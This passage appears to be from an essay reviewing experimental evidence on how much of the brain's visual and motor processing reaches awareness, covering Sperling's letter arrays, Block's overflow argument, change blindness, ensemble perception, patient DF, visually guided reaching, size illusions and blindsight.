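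Zheng and Meister consider unconscious processing mainly as a way for the brain to store information. They cite an experiment in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. The kittens' visual systems adapted to a 40-degree range of orientations instead of the usual 180, which requires learning only log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits. This is a reasonable reply to the idea that the brain unconsciously absorbs gigabits of detail, but it doesn't address walking, where the nervous system uses information to correct a step without needing to store it.

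I think the two sides mostly disagree about what to count.

Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds*, uses the Rubik's cube to show how both can be right. A skilled solver chooses a few moves a second, and the 10-bit figure covers only those choices. Each turn also involves grip, muscle coordination and corrections by touch, which the figure leaves out because they all serve the same choice. An older diagram by the engineer Karl Küpfmüller also includes this extra information, with a thick line running from the senses through the brain to the muscles and a thin one for consciousness. *16 bits per sec* (2007) reproduces it from Nørretranders's book.

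Sauerbrei accepts the low figure for conscious tasks, calling that part of the argument "pretty airtight". But the rate of information in someone's behaviour, even in a conscious task, doesn't measure how much they are aware of. Someone who presses one of two buttons once a second produces at most 1 bit a second, whether the screen shows a plain grey field or a crowded street. Someone reciting a poem by heart produces almost no information, because every word is predictable, yet they can be aware of every word. And an expert typist can copy a manuscript at 10 bits a second while thinking about something else.

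The rate at which a person takes in information also differs from the amount they have available. Someone who takes in 10 new bits a second and keeps them all for a minute has 600 bits available at the end of it. Jiang leaves open whether there is a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. The measurements do support the narrower conclusion about conscious access that people can deliberately use only a small amount of new information each second.

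### What reaches a single decision

Comparing bit rates at the senses and at the decision can't show which details are lost in between. Jiwon Yeon and Dobromir Rahnev looked at this in *The suboptimality of perceptual decision making with multiple alternatives* (2020). In one of their four experiments, people briefly saw a grid of 49 circles, with 16 in one colour and 11 in each of three others, and had to name the most common colour. On some trials they chose among all four colours. On others they chose between the most common colour and one other, and learned which two colours were the options only after the circles had disappeared.

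Suppose the visual system has a noisy estimate of how common each of four colours is. If the decision can draw on all four estimates, a person choosing between red and blue compares those two. If only the colour with the highest estimate reaches the decision, and that colour is green, the person must guess.

These two possibilities predict different scores. Suppose someone is right 70% of the time with four options. On standard assumptions about noise, they should be right about 86% of the time with two options if they have all four estimates. If they have only the winner, they should be right 80% of the time. They are right on the 70% of trials where the winner is the correct colour. On the other 30%, the winner is one of the three wrong colours. A third of the time, that colour is on offer and they pick it. Otherwise it isn't on offer, and they guess correctly half the time, which adds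 10 points.

When people chose between two options, they did worse than a model with the full set of estimates predicted. A model that kept only a summary came closer to their actual performance. Yeon and Rahnev also tested six symbols in place of four colours, and concluded from all four experiments that most of the information in the sensory representation is lost before the decision.

This is good evidence for a reduction, but it doesn't show that the reduction happens in awareness. The participants saw all four colours, and they could have had a rich experience of the grid but used very little of it in their decision. They also had to remember the grid until the options appeared, so some of the loss may be due to forgetting.

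The extreme version, in which only information about the winner is kept, conflicts with an older experiment. In *Decision processes in perception* (1961), John Swets, Wilson Tanner and Theodore Birdsall asked observers which of four time intervals had contained a faint light, and then asked for a second choice. When the first choice was wrong, the second was right 46% of the time. Guessing among the three remaining intervals would have given 33%, so the observers had kept some information about the runner-up.

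### Are reports and percepts samples?

If the brain holds a range of possibilities and a person reports only one, the report could be the most likely one or a random draw from the range. Edward Vul, Deborah Hanus and Nancy Kanwisher tested the second idea in *Attention as inference* (2009). In one experiment, people watched a rapid stream of letters and made several guesses about which one a ring had marked. Wrong guesses were often letters that had appeared just before or after the marked letter.

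One explanation is that attention arrives at the wrong moment on some trials, perhaps one letter late. If so, a late first guess should make a late second guess more likely. The alternative is that attention picks up several letters at once, some more strongly than others, and each guess is a separate draw from them. A late first guess would then not predict whether the second is early or late. The guesses fitted the second explanation, as did guesses about letters spread out in space instead of time.

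Vul, Hanus and Kanwisher concluded that people's responses and their conscious states are both samples from a wider distribution. The evidence is stronger for responses, because the experiments recorded guesses, and experience has to be inferred from them. The useful second guesses also show that the first report did not erase the other possibilities. The information missing from one answer stays in the brain for at least a short time, and another question can retrieve some of it.

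In *Bayesian sampling in visual perception* (2011), Rubén Moreno-Bote, David Knill and Alexandre Pouget showed people two overlapping sets of moving stripes. Viewers see one set in front of the other, and the order they see flips from time to time. The researchers varied two depth cues, the stripes' speed and spacing, and measured how much of the time viewers saw each order.

If percepts are samples, the time that a person spends seeing an interpretation should match its probability, and the two cues should combine as probabilities do:

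f₁₂ = f₁f₂ / [f₁f₂ + (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂)]

Here f₁ is the share of time that one order dominates when only the first cue favours it, f₂ is the share for the second cue, and f₁₂ is the share when both cues are present. If f₁ is 0.7 and f₂ is 0.6, the formula gives an f₁₂ of 0.42/(0.42 + 0.12), or about 0.78. Averaging the cues would give 0.65, and always seeing the more likely order would give 1. The measured shares followed the multiplication rule.

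This result shows that the losing interpretation still has an influence. The viewer sees only one order at a time, but over a minute the flips reflect how strong the evidence is for each. The brain doesn't need to store a list of probabilities for this to happen. Moreno-Bote, Knill and Pouget showed that a network with a few stable states can produce the same pattern if the inputs from the two cues add together and noise flips the network between states.

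### Keeping a sense of uncertainty

People are surer of some things they see than of others. They couldn't be if they had only a single sample, because one sample carries no information about how wide the distribution was. In *Evaluation of objective uncertainty in the visual system* (2009), Simon Barthelmé and Pascal Mamassian showed people two stimuli at a time and let them choose which one to judge. People did better when they could choose than when they couldn't, so they could tell which of their perceptions was more reliable and act on it.

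The brain also takes uncertainty into account when it combines the senses. Xie and Alanwar describe experiments in which people judged something by sight and touch together. When the researchers added visual noise, touch dominated the judgments, much as it would in an ideal statistical estimate. This adjustment may happen without awareness, so it is weaker evidence of what reaches the person than a deliberate choice would be. Confidence can also differ from accuracy, as in blindsight.

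A sense of uncertainty still contains much less information than the full probability distribution. Someone unsure of a line's angle might think it leans at about 45 degrees, give or take 20, or that it leans 45 degrees either to the left or to the right. A single feeling of being unsure can't distinguish the two cases.

Doubt alone is enough to make the hiker go around the frozen pond. But a hiker who sees a post and wants to be ready to greet someone also needs to know that it might be a person instead. The second-guess experiments suggest that people often have some information about the other possibility, even when their first answer leaves it out.

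## Is visual experience richer than a summary?

Someone who looks at a busy street has the impression of seeing all of it at once, in colour and in detail. If they shut their eyes, they can usually name only a few of the things that were there. The short list fits the content claim, that we are aware of a reduced version of what the brain processes, but the impression of detail doesn't. Either the impression is mistaken or people experience much more than they can report.

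### Twelve symbols in a twentieth of a second

In *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations* (1960), Sperling showed five trained observers cards of letters, or letters mixed with digits, for 50 milliseconds. When the observers tried to write down a whole card, they got about 4.3 symbols right. They did no better with twelve symbols than with six, and showing the card for half a second didn't help. Yet people in experiments like this one insist they saw more than they can remember.

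To test whether observers saw more than they could report, Sperling sampled what they had seen, as a school exam samples what a student knows. The card had three rows of four symbols, and as it vanished a high, middle or low tone indicated which row to write down. Observers could not know the row in advance, so their score on it is a fair estimate of what they had available from every row. On average, they got about three of the four symbols right, or 9.1 symbols for the whole card. That is about 41 bits from one glance. A review of the field at the time had put the maximum at 25.

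The surplus had almost disappeared when the tone came a second late. Accuracy fell to 38%, equivalent to 4.6 symbols, which is hardly more than observers managed when they wrote down the whole card. So for a fraction of a second the brain holds enough information to name most of the symbols, but most of it is gone before the person can report it. Both sides of the later argument accept this, but they disagree about whether people are aware of the symbols they never get to report.

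### Failing to notice

Some experiments suggest that people see much less than they think. In one kind, a photograph alternates with an altered copy, with a blank screen in between, until the viewer spots the difference or a minute has passed. Viewers often take a long time to find a change that looks obvious once someone points it out. This effect, called change blindness, also occurs when the change happens during an eye movement, when vision is strongly suppressed. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (Beatson, Metzger and Toscani, 2026) describes studies in which viewers frequently missed an object's disappearance or rotation, even though they knew to watch for changes. Viewers did better if the object was near the point they were looking at or was the target of the eye movement.

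Inattentional blindness is the failure to notice something in plain view because attention is on something else. In the best-known example, viewers counted basketball passes in a video, and about half missed a person in a gorilla suit who walked through the game.

Change blindness is good evidence of a limit on what people keep and use, but weak evidence about what they experienced in the first place. To notice a change, viewers have to see the first version, remember it, see the second version and compare the two, and a failure at any step leads them to report no change. The obvious explanation is that people don't consciously see what they fail to notice. They would then assume they had experienced a detailed scene all along because they find detail wherever they look, much as someone might believe a refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever they open the door. Block, in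 *Perceptual consciousness overflows cognitive access* (2011), prefers the explanation that people usually do see the thing that changes but don't categorise it in a way that lets them compare it with what comes next.

### The overflow argument

Block uses Sperling's result to argue that experience overflows access. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. After the card has gone, observers still have enough information to name three or four symbols in whichever row the tone picks out. Block puts the total at about 10.5 of the 12, a little higher than Sperling's average.
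2. Observers say that they saw all or nearly all of the symbols, which is a reason to think that this information is conscious.
3. The system that lets people report and reason about what they see can hold only about four items at once.
4. So people are conscious of more than they access.

Block claims that the observer experiences more symbols than they can use together, not that any particular symbol is out of reach. The observer could have reported any one of the symbols, but not all of them. This matters if conscious access is defined as availability for report, because each symbol is available at the moment the card vanishes.

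Critics mostly attack the second premise. Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett, among others, have defended the *generic* reply, which holds that observers at first experience only a grid of letter-like shapes, while the letters' identities remain unconscious in the brain until the tone directs attention to one row. On this view, observers did see twelve letters, as they report, but they are mistaken in thinking they saw which letters they were. Block answers that it is hard to understand how someone could see a shape as a letter without seeing it as any particular letter, and that nobody has independent evidence for such a detailed unconscious store.

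A second reply is that observers see scattered fragments of letters. Sid Kouider and colleagues showed people arrays in which some letters were flipped or rotated. People sometimes took a flipped letter in an uncued row for a normal one, which suggests that they hadn't seen it properly. But the researchers had lowered the contrast and added a mask, so people could report only 1.47 of the 4 letters in the cued row, compared with about 3.5 in the usual version. The mistakes also amounted to only 10–15%. Block concludes that the fragments in the ordinary experiment could be detailed enough to tell most of the letters apart. That is possible, but a test with such a faint image is poor evidence either way.

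A research group in Amsterdam found better evidence for overflow with a task in which the extra information lasted longer. Observers saw eight rectangles, each with its own orientation, for a quarter of a second. After a delay the rectangles reappeared, and observers had to say whether a particular one had turned. When a marker identified that rectangle only as the rectangles reappeared, people performed as if they had kept about four of them. When the marker appeared while the screen was blank, they performed as if they still had seven after one second, six after two and a half seconds, and five after four seconds. A magnetic pulse to the right prefrontal cortex, which supports working memory, lowered scores for the late marker but not for the early one. So people seem to have an intermediate store of visual information that holds more than working memory and lasts for seconds.

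Whether the contents of this store are conscious is a separate question. Block cites a study by David Soto and colleagues in which people compared a grid they said they hadn't seen with a second one shown up to five seconds later. They were right only slightly more than 55% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Block concludes from this that unconscious memory is too weak to hold five rectangles. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the researchers had masked the grid, and a weak signal leaves a weak trace whether or not anyone is aware of it. The rectangles had been in plain view, so an unconscious trace of them could be much stronger.

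Even if Block is right, his view does little to weaken the summary idea, because twelve letters or eight rectangles are still a tiny part of what the eyes send to the brain. Overflow would make the conscious summary two or three times larger than people's reports suggest, but still far from complete.

### An average without its members

Ensemble statistics, such as the average size of a set of circles, may also contribute to the impression of detail. *Value associations bias ensemble perception* describes experiments by Dan Ariely in which people saw up to 16 circles for half a second and judged whether a test circle was larger or smaller than the average. Their estimates were within about 4% of the true average, which would be 0.4 millimetres for circles with an average diameter of 10 millimetres. Yet they couldn't tell whether a particular circle had been in the display.

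This can happen because averaging cancels errors. If the visual system measures each circle with an error of about 14%, and the errors are independent, the error in the average of twelve is 14% ÷ √12, or about 4%. People could also do fairly well by looking at only a few circles. The average of four circles picked at random from this set would typically be off by about 10%, and by less if the circles were more alike. A good score on average size therefore doesn't prove that the visual system has pooled the whole group.

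Ensemble perception applies to much more than circles. *Ensemble Perception* (Whitney and Yamanashi Leib, 2018) reviews experiments in which people judged the average direction of moving dots, the average expression of a crowd of faces and how much the expressions varied among up to 16 faces. After seeing a group of animals, plants and household objects for a quarter of a second, people could rate how lifelike the group was on average, even though they couldn't recall the individual items.

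Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher (2016), in *What is the Bandwidth of Perceptual Experience?*, used these findings to explain both sides of the conflict. On their view, visual experience consists only of a few attended objects seen in detail and ensemble statistics for the rest of the scene. We seem to see the whole scene because we do have some information from all of it, and we miss changes because most of that information is about groups. The proposal implies that changes that preserve the statistics should be easy to miss, while changes that alter them should be easier to see.

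*An embarrassment of richnesses* objects that a mixed group of circles doesn't look like a group of average ones. Defenders of the summary view could answer by adding the spread of sizes to the summary, and then other statistics. *Demystifying visual awareness* goes far in this direction, with a large set of image statistics, and it attributes many of people's surprising failures to limits on how complicated a decision they can make. With enough statistics in the summary, the two sides would be arguing about how much detail survives.

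### Do people see the average without attending to it?

Zohar Bronfman and colleagues thought ensemble statistics, such as how varied a set of colours is, could show directly that people experience more than they can report. They showed people rows of coloured letters and told them in advance which row to remember. People could also say whether the colours in the other rows were varied or similar, and this extra task didn't reduce the number of letters they remembered. Bronfman and colleagues argued that nobody can see that colours are varied without seeing the colours, so people must have briefly experienced colours they couldn't report.

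Emily Ward and colleagues then repeated the experiment but changed the colour of every letter halfway through the trial, while keeping the variety the same. People still judged the variety better than chance and failed to notice the swap. Perhaps they were aware of a summary that their brains had computed from colours they were not aware of. Cohen, Dennett and Kanwisher would expect this, but people could also have missed the swap because they failed to compare the old colours with the new ones.

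In both experiments people knew that they would have to judge the colours, so they had a reason to spread their attention. Jackson-Nielsen, Cohen and Pitts (2017), in *Perception of ensemble statistics requires attention*, tested people who did not expect to judge the colours. Fifty students memorised a row of white letters while the other three rows contained letters of many different colours. After eleven trials, the colours in the other rows narrowed without warning to a few similar shades. The students then chose which of three arrays looked most like the one they had just seen, and 78% failed to pick the one with similar colours. In a second surprise test, where the letters became equal in size, 58% missed the change.

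The students could see these properties when they tried. After they learned that they would have to report colour variety as well as letters, they got the variety right 84% of the time. But they then remembered 3.1 letters instead of 3.6, so the extra task did reduce their memory for letters. *Color diversity judgments in peripheral vision* used three experiments to test whether people can still judge colour variety further from the centre of gaze without doing worse on another task, and also found evidence against this.

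This is awkward for the view that ensemble statistics fill in the unattended parts of a scene. If statistics need attention too, unattended experience might contain even less than that view allows. But the students did significantly worse than the one in three they would have got right by guessing, and most chose the array with many colours and upright letters, which looked like all the earlier trials. They may have had a rough idea of how the other rows usually looked and relied on it when the surprise question came. If so, the experiment shows that they missed the change, but it is less clear that they had no experience of the colours.

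### How much colour can disappear?

In *The limits of color awareness during active, real-world vision*, Cohen, Botch and Robertson (2020) tested colour awareness in lifelike scenes instead of letter displays. They had 160 people look around places such as an orchestra rehearsal, using virtual-reality headsets that tracked their gaze. During the fifth scene, the colour slowly faded everywhere except in a circle that stayed centred on the person's gaze. The area outside the circle then stayed grey for the last eight seconds of the scene.

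| Radius of the coloured circle | People who didn't notice |
|---|---|
| 10° | 30% |
| 17.5° | 50% |
| 25° | 65% |
| 32.5° | 83% |

With the smallest circle of colour, which covers less than 5% of the visual field, nearly a third of people failed to notice that almost everything they could see was grey, though the other 70% did. Once the researchers explained the trick and put people back in the scene, everyone could see the grey, so the limits of the eye don't explain why some had missed it. In a second experiment, 20 people watched for the loss of colour, and on average still couldn't reliably detect it beyond about 37.5° from the centre of gaze.

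Because the colour faded gradually, this is partly another test of change detection, and a person might have experienced the grey without noticing that anything had changed. Still, the result weakens Block's second premise, which relies on people's impression of seeing everything. Anyone who would have called the scene colourful while most of it was grey had an impression that didn't match the scene. In Sperling's experiment the impression had some support, since people could name the symbols that a tone cued.

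### Filling in the edges

If the impression of detail doesn't come from the scene, the brain might add it. In the uniformity illusion, people stare at the centre of a display whose middle and edges have different patterns, and after a while the edges seem to take on the pattern in the middle. Beatson and colleagues report that Marte Otten and colleagues tested in 2026 whether people had merely stopped attending to the edges. Once people said the display looked uniform, the researchers changed the middle to match the true edges, so that the display really was uniform. Many people still saw the illusory colour or size at the edges for several seconds, which is hard to explain as mere inattention.

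I think an earlier study of the same illusion is more useful evidence about experience than any number of missed changes.

Staring at a tilted pattern makes the next pattern look tilted the other way. Marta Suárez-Pinilla and colleagues used this aftereffect to check what the visual system had registered while people experienced the illusion. The aftereffect followed the real orientation of the patterns at the edges, even though people had reported seeing a different one. So at least part of the visual system had kept the true orientations that experience had lost. People described an appearance that differed from what their brains had processed, rather than merely failing to report the real one, which supports the content claim for experience and not only for report.

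The illusion also suggests why a short summary could feel detailed. If we are aware of a reconstruction, as Kanai and colleagues proposed, it can look complete while containing little information about the edges of the scene. The brain fills in the edges selectively. Beatson, Metzger and Toscani found that the brightness of the spot where people looked affected how bright another region seemed only when both belonged to the same object.

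Memory might supply some of the colour we experience in peripheral vision. Zivsak, Mynick and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Predictive scene memory enhances peripheral color awareness during active vision*. Twelve people studied virtual scenes and later turned their heads towards a view that was grey outside a central circle. Before turning, half of them saw a neighbouring part of the same scene, and the other half saw a plain grey image. Each person had one critical trial. Two of the six people in the first group noticed the missing colour, and none of the six in the second group did. If the preview made no difference, there would still be a 23% chance that both people who noticed were in the first group, so the result is at most a reason to run a larger study.

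Another possibility is that people overrate what they see at the edges of their vision, which researchers call inflation, but the evidence is mixed. Beatson and colleagues made tilt judgments equally accurate at the centre of gaze and 30° away from it, then asked people which of their two answers they trusted more. People tended to trust the central one, the opposite of what inflation predicts. When the task was to recognise a scene as a beach or a forest, which suits peripheral vision, they were more confident about the periphery. Overconfidence therefore can't fully explain why the edges seem so detailed.

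### Poor experience or poor report?

Haun, Tononi and colleagues argue in *Are we underestimating the richness of visual experience?* (2017) that visual experience seems poor because experimenters ask so little about it. In *The complexity of human subjective experience during binocular rivalry* (2025), Yilmaz, Pabel and colleagues make a similar criticism of studies that show each eye a different picture, which typically reduce what people see to a few set categories. Haun and Tononi restated the case for richness in *The unfathomable richness of seeing* (2025).

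The complaint is fair for experiments in which people press one of two buttons. It has less force against Sperling's whole-report test, where observers could write down as many symbols as they liked but reported only about four. Memory limited their reports, so giving them more room to answer wouldn't have helped.

One remedy, used in *What can we experience and report on a rapidly presented image?*, is to let people describe a briefly shown picture in their own words and measure how specific the words are to that picture. Words that fit one picture and few others show that the viewer took in more than a vague gist. But words are lossy too. "Blue hatchback" leaves out the exact shade, so Hirschhorn and Mudrik (2024), in *More than words*, were right to ask whether free reports can measure richness at all.

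*How much can we differentiate at a brief glance* proposes instead to measure how well people can distinguish what they saw from a huge number of alternatives they didn't see. Someone who could pick the right picture out of a million would have shown about 20 bits of information, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. But the result depends heavily on the alternatives. A viewer who remembers only "a beach with two people" can reject nearly every frame from a random collection of films. The test could show that experience contains more than this only if the alternatives included pictures like the same beach with the umbrella moved, and change-blindness experiments suggest that people are bad at noticing such differences.

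More options can only raise the estimate of what people can report. They can't show whether people also experience things they can't report, because researchers normally find out what people experience by asking them. Block calls this the methodological puzzle of consciousness research. He proposes looking for the hypothesis that best fits all the evidence, including evidence from the brain, and some researchers now compare brain activity with and without report. To show this way that people experienced the uncued rows of Sperling's letters, researchers would have to find that the brain activity for those rows resembles the activity in uncontroversial cases of conscious experience. Both sides would first have to agree on what that activity is.

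## How much can the brain control without awareness?

Researchers can watch what people do as well as ask them what they see. To pick up a cup, a person has to open their hand to about the right width and turn it to about the right angle. If they do this correctly but can't describe the width or angle, or describe it wrongly, their brain has used visual information that they can't report.

In 1992 the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and David Milner proposed that the brain has two visual systems, one for perception and one for action. Both begin in the early visual areas at the back of the brain. The *ventral stream* runs down into the temporal lobe and produces what we see, which lets us recognise things and talk about them. The *dorsal stream* runs up into the parietal lobe and guides movements such as reaching and grasping. In a 2007 review, Milner and Goodale explain that both streams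 process the structure and location of objects, and differ mainly in how their output is used. Recognising a cup requires a description that stays the same as the viewer walks round it, while grasping it depends on its size and its position relative to the hand at that moment.

If this is right, the brain uses the same early signals to work out separately what we see and how to guide the hand, so what we see is not a summary of the information that guides the hand.

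### Patient DF

Much of the original evidence came from one woman, whom researchers call DF. In 1988, when she was 34, carbon monoxide poisoning starved her brain of oxygen and damaged it on both sides, including a region of the ventral stream that people use to recognise objects. She could still see colours and textures, but she couldn't identify even simple geometric shapes.

*How do the two visual streams interact with each other?* describes an experiment in which researchers turned a large slot to different angles. The angles DF reported had little or no relationship to the real ones. But she had no difficulty reaching out to put her hand or a card through the slot, and video recordings showed her hand turning the right way as soon as it began to move. In a later version, she held a plaque and tried to match the slot's angle without reaching towards it. She failed, but she could post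 the same plaque through the slot accurately.

DF showed the same contrast with wooden blocks that differed in width and length but had the same area, weight, texture and colour. She couldn't tell a square block from a rectangular one, or show a block's width with her finger and thumb. But when she reached to pick a block up, she opened her finger and thumb wider for wider blocks, well before she touched them. Goodale, Milner and colleagues (1991), in *A neurological dissociation between perceiving objects and grasping them*, called the guidance of her movements "strikingly accurate".

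Later work found that her movements were not quite normal. Himmelbach and colleagues found that she was slightly but significantly worse at posting the card than 20 new control participants of her age, and that she chose less suitable places to grip smooth, pebble-shaped objects. *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis* (Whitwell, Milner and Goodale, 2014) looked across several studies and found that her grip also changed less with the width of a block than other people's did. But her estimates of width were at chance throughout, so the gap between what she could do and what she could report remained far larger than anyone else's.

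DF also has damage in the dorsal stream, and she makes gross errors when she points at things far from the centre of her vision. Hesse and Schenk (2013), in *Grasping and Pointing in Visual Periphery*, considered whether her dorsal damage causes these errors, as Whitwell and colleagues believe, or whether some visually guided movements need an intact ventral stream. The second explanation would make the two systems less independent than the hypothesis suggests.

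Schenk also suggested that DF's grasping depended on touch, and that she normally made up for poor vision by using what she had felt on earlier attempts. When he used a mirror to show her an object where there was only empty air, her grip stopped varying with the object's width. Whitwell and colleagues replied that closing a hand on nothing is a mime, which people base on what they perceive, and DF doesn't perceive the shape. They repeated the experiment with a real object behind the mirror, keeping its width constant while the width of the object in the mirror varied from trial to trial. She could no longer judge the width by touch, but her grip still varied with the width shown in the mirror. This is a good answer to Schenk, though it adds the assumption that the dorsal system needs some contact at the end of a movement to stay engaged.

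Her ability also disappears quickly. Two seconds after researchers took a block away, her grip no longer reflected its width when she showed how she would have picked it up. Other people's grip still does after 30 seconds. A general memory problem doesn't explain the failure, because DF could mime picking up an orange and a strawberry with her hand suitably open for each. The information that guides her hand seems to be usable only while the object is there, which fits Koch's description of zombie agents as routines that deal only with the present.

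### Reaching for a target that moves

DF's brain may have changed in unusual ways after her accident, so researchers have looked for similar effects in healthy people. When people look and point at a light to one side, their eyes usually jump first and their hand follows. The jump tends to fall about 10% short, and a second, smaller eye movement corrects it.

Goodale, Denis Pélisson and Claude Prablanc made use of this in 1986. On some trials they moved the target slightly nearer or further away during the eye movement, when the brain suppresses vision, so that the eyes landed with an error that looked much like the usual one. Participants couldn't see their hand once it had started to move. None of them could report that the target had jumped, but their hands landed at its new position and took no longer than usual to get there. Gaveau, Pisella and colleagues (2013), in *Automatic online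 control of motor adjustments in reaching and grasping*, review this experiment and those that followed:

| When the target moved | Did people notice? | Share of the shift that the hand corrected | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| During the eye movement, nearer or further | No | All of it | About none |
| During the eye movement, sideways | No | About 90% | 65–80 ms |
| As the hand set off | Yes | 88–100% | About 25 ms |
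| As the hand reached its top speed | Yes | 20–40% | Not given |

In the sideways version, the whole movement normally took about 420 milliseconds, and the hand began to change course 142–167 milliseconds after the target moved. The last two rows come from an experiment in which people plainly saw the target move. Their hands corrected just as smoothly, so the correction doesn't depend on being unaware of the change. Having enough time left mattered more. Another group found corrections when the whole reach lasted about 300 milliseconds, but none when it lasted only 210.

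The participants in the 1986 experiment could see the target, and once their eyes had landed they could see it in its new position. They didn't notice that it had moved or that they had changed course to follow it. The experiment is good evidence that the brain can correct a reach without awareness of the correction, but not that it can guide a movement using something the person doesn't see. Gaveau and colleagues support that second claim with other studies, in which a mask hid the stimulus and the hand still responded to it.

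Laure Pisella and colleagues (2000) tested whether people could deliberately prevent the correction. Participants pointed at a target on a touch screen, and on 20% of trials it shifted by 3.5 degrees as the hand set off. In one session they had to follow the target when it moved, and in another they had to stop their hand immediately. Even when they were supposed to stop, they made a significant number of corrections towards the new position. Brian Day and Ian Lyon found a similar result when they asked people to move their hand in the opposite direction when a target shifted. The hand began to follow the target after about 125 milliseconds and started to go the way the person intended only after about 200 milliseconds.

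Both of these experiments show a failure of deliberate control, not a lack of awareness. Someone can see the target move, intend to stop, and still watch their hand go after it. Evidence that a process is automatic is therefore not enough to show that it is unconscious. Umberto Castiello, Yves Paulignan and Marc Jeannerod provided more direct evidence of control without awareness in 1991, when they found that people became aware of a change in the target only after their hand had begun to respond to it.

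People can also be wrong about movements they make on purpose. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Jeannerod had people draw a straight line towards a target while seeing only the line on a screen, not their hand. On some trials a computer tilted the line, so they had to move their hand at an angle to make it look straight. They did this well, but when asked which way their hand had gone, they tended to describe a path close to the one on the screen. According to Gaveau and colleagues, conscious estimates of where the hand is depend mostly on vision rather than on sensations from the limb. Some part of the brain must have set the true direction to produce the movement, even though the person reported a different one.

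### Does the hand see through illusions?

If the hand has its own visual system, an illusion that changes how big something looks might not change how wide the hand opens to pick it up. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a disc looks smaller among large circles and larger among small ones. Salvatore Aglioti, Joseph DeSouza and Goodale tested this in 1995 with plastic discs. As *Looking at the Ebbinghaus illusion* explains, half of the participants had to pick up the left disc if the two looked the same size and the right disc if they looked different, and the other half did the reverse. Their choices showed that the illusion had fooled them, but how wide they opened their hand depended mostly on the disc's real size.

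The original data from this experiment were less clear than writers often suggest when they cite it as proof that grasping escapes the illusion. The surrounding circles changed the opening of the hand by 1.6 millimetres, which *How prism adaptation reveals the distinct use of size and positions* puts at about 65% of the effect on people's judgments.

Volker Franz and others argued that even the remaining difference came from how the experimenters measured perception. In the judgment task, people directly compared two discs, each in misleading surroundings, but in the grasping task they picked up only one. A direct comparison makes the illusion about 50% larger than two separate judgments do. Correcting for this raises the effect on the hand from 65% to about 98% of the effect on perception (0.65 × 1.5).

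In another defence, Goodale and others suggested that the circles may have affected the hand because the fingers were avoiding them as they would real obstacles. In the usual display, the small circles are too close to the disc for fingers to fit between, so people might open their hand wider to clear them.

Kopiske, Bruno and colleagues (2016), in *The functional subdivision of the visual brain*, tested both explanations with 144 people in four laboratories, using methods that reviewers had approved in advance. They added displays with either large circles close to the disc or small circles further away. People should open their hand wider for the close circles if they are avoiding obstacles, but wider for the small circles if the illusion is responsible. They opened their hand wider for the small, distant circles, as the illusion predicts.

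The illusion also had about the same effect on grasping as on judgments of size, after Kopiske and colleagues adjusted for how strongly each measure responds to real changes in size. In earlier work, when a disc was 1 millimetre wider, people who showed its size with finger and thumb moved them about 1.6 millimetres further apart, while people who grasped it opened their hand only about 0.8 millimetres wider. The claim that this illusion doesn't affect grasping therefore looks wrong.

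The results differ for other illusions. In *Why some size illusions affect grip aperture* (Smeets, Kleijn and colleagues, 2020), a version of the diagonal illusion changed people's judgments of size by about 10% but had no effect on grasping. In one experiment in *A double dissociation between action and perception in bimanual grasping*, an illusion made the longer of two objects look shorter. People who reached for the objects with both hands spread their hands 260 millimetres apart for the longer object and 253 for the shorter. People who used their hands to show how long the objects looked wrongly showed the longer object as shorter, at 205 millimetres compared with 215.

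Smeets and colleagues suggest that people grasp an object by moving each finger to a position on its edge, without using its size. On their account, the Ebbinghaus illusion is unusual because it distorts where the edges seem to be as well as how large the object looks. If so, when an illusion doesn't affect someone's grasp, the brain could be using a property that the illusion doesn't distort, rather than a second, more accurate measurement of size. Action would still rely on something that people's reports about size leave out.

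### Is blindsight really blind?

Whitwell and colleagues compare DF with people who have blindsight, and describe a young woman with damage to her primary visual cortex (V1) who adjusted her grip to objects she couldn't perceive. They suggest that some visual signals reach the parietal lobe through the midbrain, bypassing V1. But most of the interest in blindsight comes from deliberate choices rather than grasping. *Visual perception from the perspective of a representational, non-reductionistic, level-dependent account* recounts early experiments with a patient called DB, who could point quite accurately at lights he said he couldn't see. He also did well above chance when guessing whether a figure was an X or an O.

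The most studied patient, GY, lost almost all of V1 on the left side of his brain in a traffic accident when he was eight, and says he lost all his vision to the right. As a boy he used to walk into lamp-posts. Yet in some experiments he can tell almost perfectly which way an unseen spot is moving.

The usual interpretation is that GY's brain uses visual information that he is not aware of. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that GY is aware of it. On this view, people with blindsight have a strange, very poor kind of conscious vision that they are reluctant to call seeing.

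The argument relies on signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can detect a signal from how much evidence they need before they will say "yes" (their criterion). Suppose that the evidence for a light varies from moment to moment, with an average of 0 when there is no light and 2 when there is, measured in standard deviations. Someone who says "yes" only when the evidence is above 3 will miss about 84% of the lights. But if the same light appears in one of two intervals and the person has to choose between them, they will be right about 92% of the time by picking the one with more evidence. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about as strict as the one in this example when he had to say "yes" or "no", but that he showed almost no bias in forced choices.

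Phillips's most direct evidence is that GY's answers change with the question. Petra Stoerig and Erhardt Barth flashed a bright light at many places in his blind field. He hardly ever responded when he had to press a button if he saw something, but when he had to press it if he was *aware* of something, he responded across large parts of the same area. In another experiment, GY knew where a black circle would appear, and he detected it on 98% and 97% of trials at two locations. He reported being aware of it on 65% and 62% of them. Overgaard, Fehl and colleagues (2008) also concluded in *Seeing without Seeing?* that their patient GR's abilities did not reflect unconscious vision.

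Other results are harder for Phillips to explain. Navindra Persaud and Cowey asked GY to say where a striped patch had *not* appeared. When the patch had high contrast, he wrongly chose its real location 62% of the time, almost as often as he chose it when asked to find the patch (64%). They reasoned that he would have avoided that location if he had been aware of the patch. Phillips answers that GY may have used the rule "choose as before, unless I see it", and with such a strict standard for seeing he would rarely have switched. That is possible, but GY would have done much better by choosing the location with the weaker signal, so Phillips's explanation requires that he didn't do this.

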